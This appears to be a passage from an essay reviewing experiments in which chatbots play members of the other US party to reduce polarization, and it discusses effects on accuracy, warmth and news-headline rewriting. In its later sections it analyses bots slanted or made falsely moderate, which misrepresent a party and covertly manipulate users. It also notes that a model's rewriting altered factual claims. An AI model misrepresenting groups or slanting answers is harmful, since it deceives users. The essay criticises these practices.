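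Voters' survey answers don't settle this worry, because people of both parties oppose undemocratic acts more firmly than they oppose the candidates who commit them. In the megastudy's control group, average support was 26.5 out of 100 for undemocratic practices but 52.5 for candidates of one's own party who had violated democratic principles. A Democrat who correctly learns that most Republicans reject such practices may still reasonably fear how they will vote.

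Leaders can provide some of the reassurance themselves. Participants in the megastudy watched an advertisement in which the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah in 2020 promised to accept the result. The advertisement reduced support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points, less than half as much as the best correction did. It reduced support for violence by 2.0 points, slightly more than that same correction.

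## Experiments in which a model speaks for a party

A chatbot can also correct people's beliefs about the other party by answering questions as a member of that party would. In experiments with Americans, ten minutes with such a chatbot made Democrats warmer toward Republicans and seems to have made their beliefs about Republicans more accurate, but most of the increase in warmth was gone within a week.

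Lira Luttges and colleagues call these conversations synthetic contact, after the older theory that contact between groups reduces prejudice. They ran five experiments with 3,960 partisans in total:

| Participants | Conversation with the bot | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 608 from both parties | 3 minutes on immigration | A conversation with a person |
| 500 from both parties | 10 minutes on the environment | Nothing |
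| 679 Democrats | 10 minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs, or a video game |
| 1,069 from both parties | 5 minutes on immigration | A chat about cats and dogs |
| 1,104 Democrats | 5 minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs |

### Avoiding the other side

Many partisans avoid talking to their opponents, so the first experiment tested whether they mind talking to a bot less than talking to a person. Participants chose repeatedly between talking with the other side for three minutes and writing about their own death for some length of time. The conversation would be with a live person for some participants and with a bot for others. The researchers adjusted the writing time until each participant found the two options equally unpleasant. Participants had to carry out their last choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

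On average, three minutes with a live opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of writing about death, and three minutes with a bot was as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes. The medians were only 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so most people minded the bot only slightly less than the person. A minority would write for a long time to avoid a live opponent, and bots are most useful for reaching these people.

### What people learned in ten minutes

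In the second experiment, Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party feels about environmentally friendly products, talked to GPT-4o playing a typical member of that party, and guessed again. GPT-4o's instructions named the party but didn't specify any positions.

At first, Democrats were badly wrong about Republicans (d = 1.49) and Republicans were slightly wrong about Democrats (d = 0.24). The next table shows the typical participant's error on the five-point scale and how warmly participants rated the other party from 0 to 100.

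| | Democrats, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, before | Republicans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error about the other party | 1.68 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Warmth toward the other party | 22.6 | 27.8 | 35.9 | 39.5 |

Republicans' average guess was only 0.19 points too low, but their error was 0.70 because some of them guessed far too high and others far too low. These mistakes cancel out in the average guess, but each person's mistake still counts toward the error.

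Averaged over both parties, the error shrank by 0.39 points and warmth rose by 4.3. This experiment had no control group, so we can't be sure the conversation caused the improvement in accuracy. People who answer the same six questions twice in 15 minutes may reconsider their first answers even without a conversation. Democrats would have become more accurate just by drifting toward the middle of the scale. The later experiments had control groups, but they measured warmth or behavior, not accuracy.

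Gains in accuracy and warmth were also less closely connected than the averages suggest. Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate tended to become warmer too (a correlation of 0.22), but for Republicans the correlation was −0.01. Republicans' feelings probably improved for some other reason, perhaps because the bot was civil. About half of each party became warmer, and most of the others didn't change.

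### Control groups and the week after

The third experiment is the best evidence that the bot itself made people warmer toward the other party. Democrats who had talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 for those who had argued with a bot about cats and dogs and 17.1 for those who had played Space Invaders. Chatting with a bot about just any subject is therefore not enough to raise the rating.

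The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate all the conversations from the last four experiments. In the third experiment, it rated the Republican bot about as friendly as the cats-and-dogs bot and slightly less empathic, so a pleasant manner doesn't explain the result. The bots differed most clearly in what they said. About 46% of the party bots' messages contradicted a stereotype of the party, and in the second experiment only 1.5% confirmed one.

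GPT-5.4-mini judged whether a message contradicted a stereotype, not whether it was true. When one Democrat complained that traditional values are closed-minded, the bot replied that many Republicans "are working hard to find common ground". This claim may be right, but it is vague, and nobody checked it against a survey.

In the fourth experiment, participants chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes. After talking to a party bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. The effect is modest, but it is a change in what people did, not just in how they rated a group.

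The fifth experiment measured how long the warmth lasted. Immediately after five minutes with the Republican bot, Democrats were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the control group (d = 0.46). A week later, the difference was 1.03 points (d = 0.05), which could easily be due to chance.

Lira Luttges and colleagues also contacted participants from the third experiment a week later. Combining both follow-ups gives a d of 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.23. The remaining effect was largest among the most extreme partisans. The combined estimate is probably a little high because it doesn't adjust for how warm people were at the start, which the third experiment didn't measure. In the fifth experiment, this adjustment reduces d from 0.11 to 0.05.

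The researchers also rewrote the party bot's instructions for the last two experiments, so it was not simply a typical partisan. They told it to acknowledge what was reasonable about the user's side, admit where its own side gets things wrong, and emphasize shared values. They told the control bot to debate. Some of the effect may therefore come from how agreeable the party bot was.

### A bot that agrees with the user

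Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when a bot from the other party is unexpectedly agreeable. They asked 1,983 American partisans to pick a political issue and write down their position. Each participant then exchanged up to four messages with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly chose the bot's party and whether it would agree with the participant.

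The table shows how three of the groups differed from participants whose bot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. All scales run from 0 to 100, and an asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward own party | −2.3 | −1.0 | −0.7* |
| Warmth toward the other party | +0.9* | +4.3 | +2.3 |
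| Perceived distance from own party on the issue | +5.4 | +1.0* | +0.8* |
| Perceived distance from the other party on the issue | −2.2 | −11.3 | −1.4* |

The bot from the other party that agreed with participants had the largest effect. It made them warmer toward that party and made them see its position as much closer to their own. A disagreeing bot from their own party also narrowed the gap between their feelings about the two parties, but mainly by making them cooler toward their own party. Participants' own positions didn't become clearly more moderate or more extreme in any group. Support for violence and undemocratic practices didn't change, though it was low from the start.

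The result for the disagreeing bot from the other party is harder to interpret. About 37% of people who talked to it didn't notice that it mostly disagreed with them. Among those who did notice, warmth rose by only 0.7 points. The instructions for disagreeing bots also explained that people exaggerate party differences and told the bot to correct this mistake, so the experiment can't show how people react to a bot that behaves like a caricature.

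At least four weeks later, the effects on warmth had disappeared. People whose own party's bot had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own view. People whom the other party's bot had agreed with still saw that party as 4.6 points closer, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Participants enjoyed agreement from their own side most, and those in the other three groups trusted AI less afterward. People who had talked to a bot from the other party were also less willing to discuss politics again with the group the bot represented. This probably reflects a preference for talking to one's own side rather than an effect of the bot, since the comparison group was answering about its own party. The result doesn't contradict Lira Luttges and colleagues' finding that a bot made people more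 willing to meet a real opponent.

### Edited news and simulated readers

An experiment on news headlines suggests that developers could get misleading results if they try to improve a party bot by testing versions on simulated partisans before paying for a study with people. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had the OpenAI model o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and summaries from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, to make conservatives trust them more. They tested the rewritten versions on people and on simulated readers that matched those people in age, race, gender and attitudes.

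In the first version, o3-mini only replaced charged words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism". This made no difference to how 176 conservatives rated the headlines. But simulated conservatives found the reworded headlines less biased, more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the columnist's view. This happened with all six models that the researchers used to simulate readers.

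In the second version, o3-mini could also change how the headline presented the issue. This also worked on people. The table shows the change in conservatives' ratings, in points on seven-point scales, with o3-mini playing the simulated readers.

| Rating | People | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | +0.19 | +0.48 |
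| Willing to consider the view | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Liberals trusted the rewritten headlines slightly more than the originals, although three of the six models predicted that liberals would react badly. The rewriting worked best on real readers who distrust the media. How strongly readers identified with their political side made no difference, although all six models predicted that the rewriting would win the most trust from those who identified strongly.

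Conservatives trusted the new headlines more, but the rewriting also changed what the headlines claimed. When other conservatives compared the originals with the second version, they judged 38% of the time that a factual claim had changed. The original headline of one column called an executive order a license to discriminate, while the second version said the order is "viewed as permitting discrimination".

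### When an inaccurate bot helps

The bots that Lira Luttges and colleagues built were more extreme than the partisans they represented, and yet users' beliefs became more accurate. The researchers conclude that a guide only has to be "less wrong than the learner". A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose that a user moves some fraction *w* of the way from her own guess toward the bot's position. Then

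new error = (1 − *w*) × user's old error + *w* × bot's error

where an error is positive if the figure is too high and negative if it is too low.

If the user and the bot are wrong in the same direction, the claim holds exactly. Democrats' average guess about Republicans was 1.57 points too low, and the bot's position was 0.64 points too low, so any move toward the bot's position made that guess more accurate.

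A bot that is more wrong than the user can still help if the two are wrong in opposite directions. Republicans' average guess about Democrats was 0.19 points too low, while the Democratic bot's answer was 0.43 points too high. A Republican with the average guess would therefore end up closer to the truth if she moved less than about 61% of the way toward the bot's answer. The bot can also help by pulling scattered guesses together. The typical individual Republican was off by 0.70 points, more than the bot, even though Republicans' average guess was off by only 0.19.

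But the same bot would make some people less accurate. If Republicans moved a third of the way toward the Democratic bot, those who started between about 4.06 and 4.58 on the scale would end up further from the true figure of 4.15. If Republicans' guesses roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be in this group. Their guesses were nearly right to begin with, and an improvement in the average would hide their loss of accuracy.

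A bot can also make most users less accurate if the model exaggerates an issue more than the public does. On health insurance, the real gap between the parties in Jeoung and colleagues' data was 1.80 points. People's average estimate was 2.25, while GPT-3.5's was 4.60. If someone with the average estimate moved a third of the way toward GPT-3.5's, their new estimate would be 3.03, and their error would grow from 0.45 to 1.23. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it was placing the parties on a scale rather than talking with users. But Lira Luttges and colleagues measured accuracy only on green products, where Democrats were very wrong, so their result may not extend to issues people know better. By the same reasoning, a bot should be most useful for showing how much conservatives care about people who suffer, because people badly underestimate this and models mostly don't.

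The claim is also a poor standard for judging a deliberately slanted bot, because such a bot can be less wrong than the average user and still improve her beliefs much less than an accurate bot would. A larger slant would make her beliefs less accurate. If a company's bot put conservatives' score on the relevance of harm at 2.0, a user who started with the average guess of 2.46 and moved a third of the way would end up at 2.31, further from the true score of 3.43. The company could also keep the bot accurate on subjects that users are likely to check and slant its answers on the rest.

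A Democrat could be more inclined to believe a bot about what Republicans think if it openly speaks for Republicans, because it seems like a good source on their views. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people are harder to persuade when they learn that a chatbot favors the other party, but this resistance may not extend to what the chatbot says about that party's views.

### Bots that are too moderate

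Someone with good intentions could also slant a bot by making it more moderate than the people it represents. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a proposal by Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni to reduce prejudice with AI that deliberately contradicts stereotypes. They contrast this with their own approach, which asks the model to portray a typical partisan. An accurate portrayal should contradict an exaggerated stereotype anyway.

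The agreeing bot in Kim and colleagues' experiment is close to a test of a falsely moderate portrayal. Whatever the participant had written, the bot began by saying that it agreed "from the viewpoint of many" members of the other party. On some issues many members would agree, but on others hardly any would. The experiment didn't measure whether participants' beliefs about the party became more accurate. Some participants' beliefs probably did, since people usually exaggerate the distance between the parties. But a Democrat who already knew where Republicans stood on her issue would have ended up with a less accurate view of them while feeling warmer toward them.

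Participants seem to have doubted the agreeing bot from the other party. On average, they rated how accurately it represented that party below the midpoint of a five-point scale. These ratings don't show that the bot was wrong, because people with an exaggerated picture of Republicans would also doubt an accurate bot.

A serious argument for making a bot sound more moderate than its party is that users may move only part of the way toward its position. If so, a bot that overshoots the truth can bring them closer to it than an accurate bot would. The table applies the formula to a Democrat who starts with the average guess about Republicans and green products (2.16; the true value is 3.73) and moves a third of the remaining distance toward the bot in each conversation.

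| Bot's position | Error after one conversation | Error after ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own (3.08) | 1.26 | 0.66 |
| Matched to the survey (3.73) | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| Falsely moderate, the same as Democrats (4.15) | 0.91 | 0.39 |

After one conversation, the falsely moderate bot leaves her with the most accurate belief. After ten, the matched bot leaves her with a far more accurate one, because she has almost adopted its position. Real users may not keep changing their beliefs this way, since effects fade between conversations. But the moderate bot's advantage exists only if users partly believe it, and it would mislead anyone who already had an accurate belief or who believed it fully.

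A falsely moderate bot also misrepresents the people it speaks for. A Republican who opposes abortion on principle might reasonably object to a bot that tells Democrats her party mostly agrees with them. Users who later meet real Republicans or see a poll may feel deceived, and may then distrust accurate reassurance too. If the developer hides the misrepresentation, it is covertly manipulating users, even if it aims to make people like each other more.

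A bot matched to survey data avoids these problems, but it is harder to build than one told to be agreeable because its developer needs recent surveys on every subject users might raise. A single bot that always gives the average Republican answer would also hide how much Republicans disagree with each other. The developer could address this by giving each user a different simulated Republican, chosen so that the full set matches the survey, and having the bot state what share of the party agrees with its views.

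Lira Luttges and colleagues expect that bots matched to survey data would do better than theirs, but they didn't test this. Nobody appears to have compared a matched bot with a falsely moderate one. The nearest experiment, *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026), was about nationality rather than parties. The researchers built a bot from a recorded discussion among Chinese students in Japan, then had Japanese students either talk to it or read the same material as a document. Attitudes improved in both conditions, with no statistically significant difference between them, though the results for anxiety and for seeing the other group's perspective leaned in the bot's favor. Students who used the bot found it hard to picture the individuals behind the group it represented.

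That experiment compared two ways of presenting the same accurate material, so it can't show whether accuracy matters. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning Democrats to talk to a bot whose views match Republicans' survey answers, to a bot that is more moderate than real Republicans, or to a control conversation. They could then measure participants' beliefs about Republicans and warmth toward them. Finally, they could show everyone the real survey figures and measure warmth again, to see whether people who had talked to the moderate bot lost any warmth they had gained.
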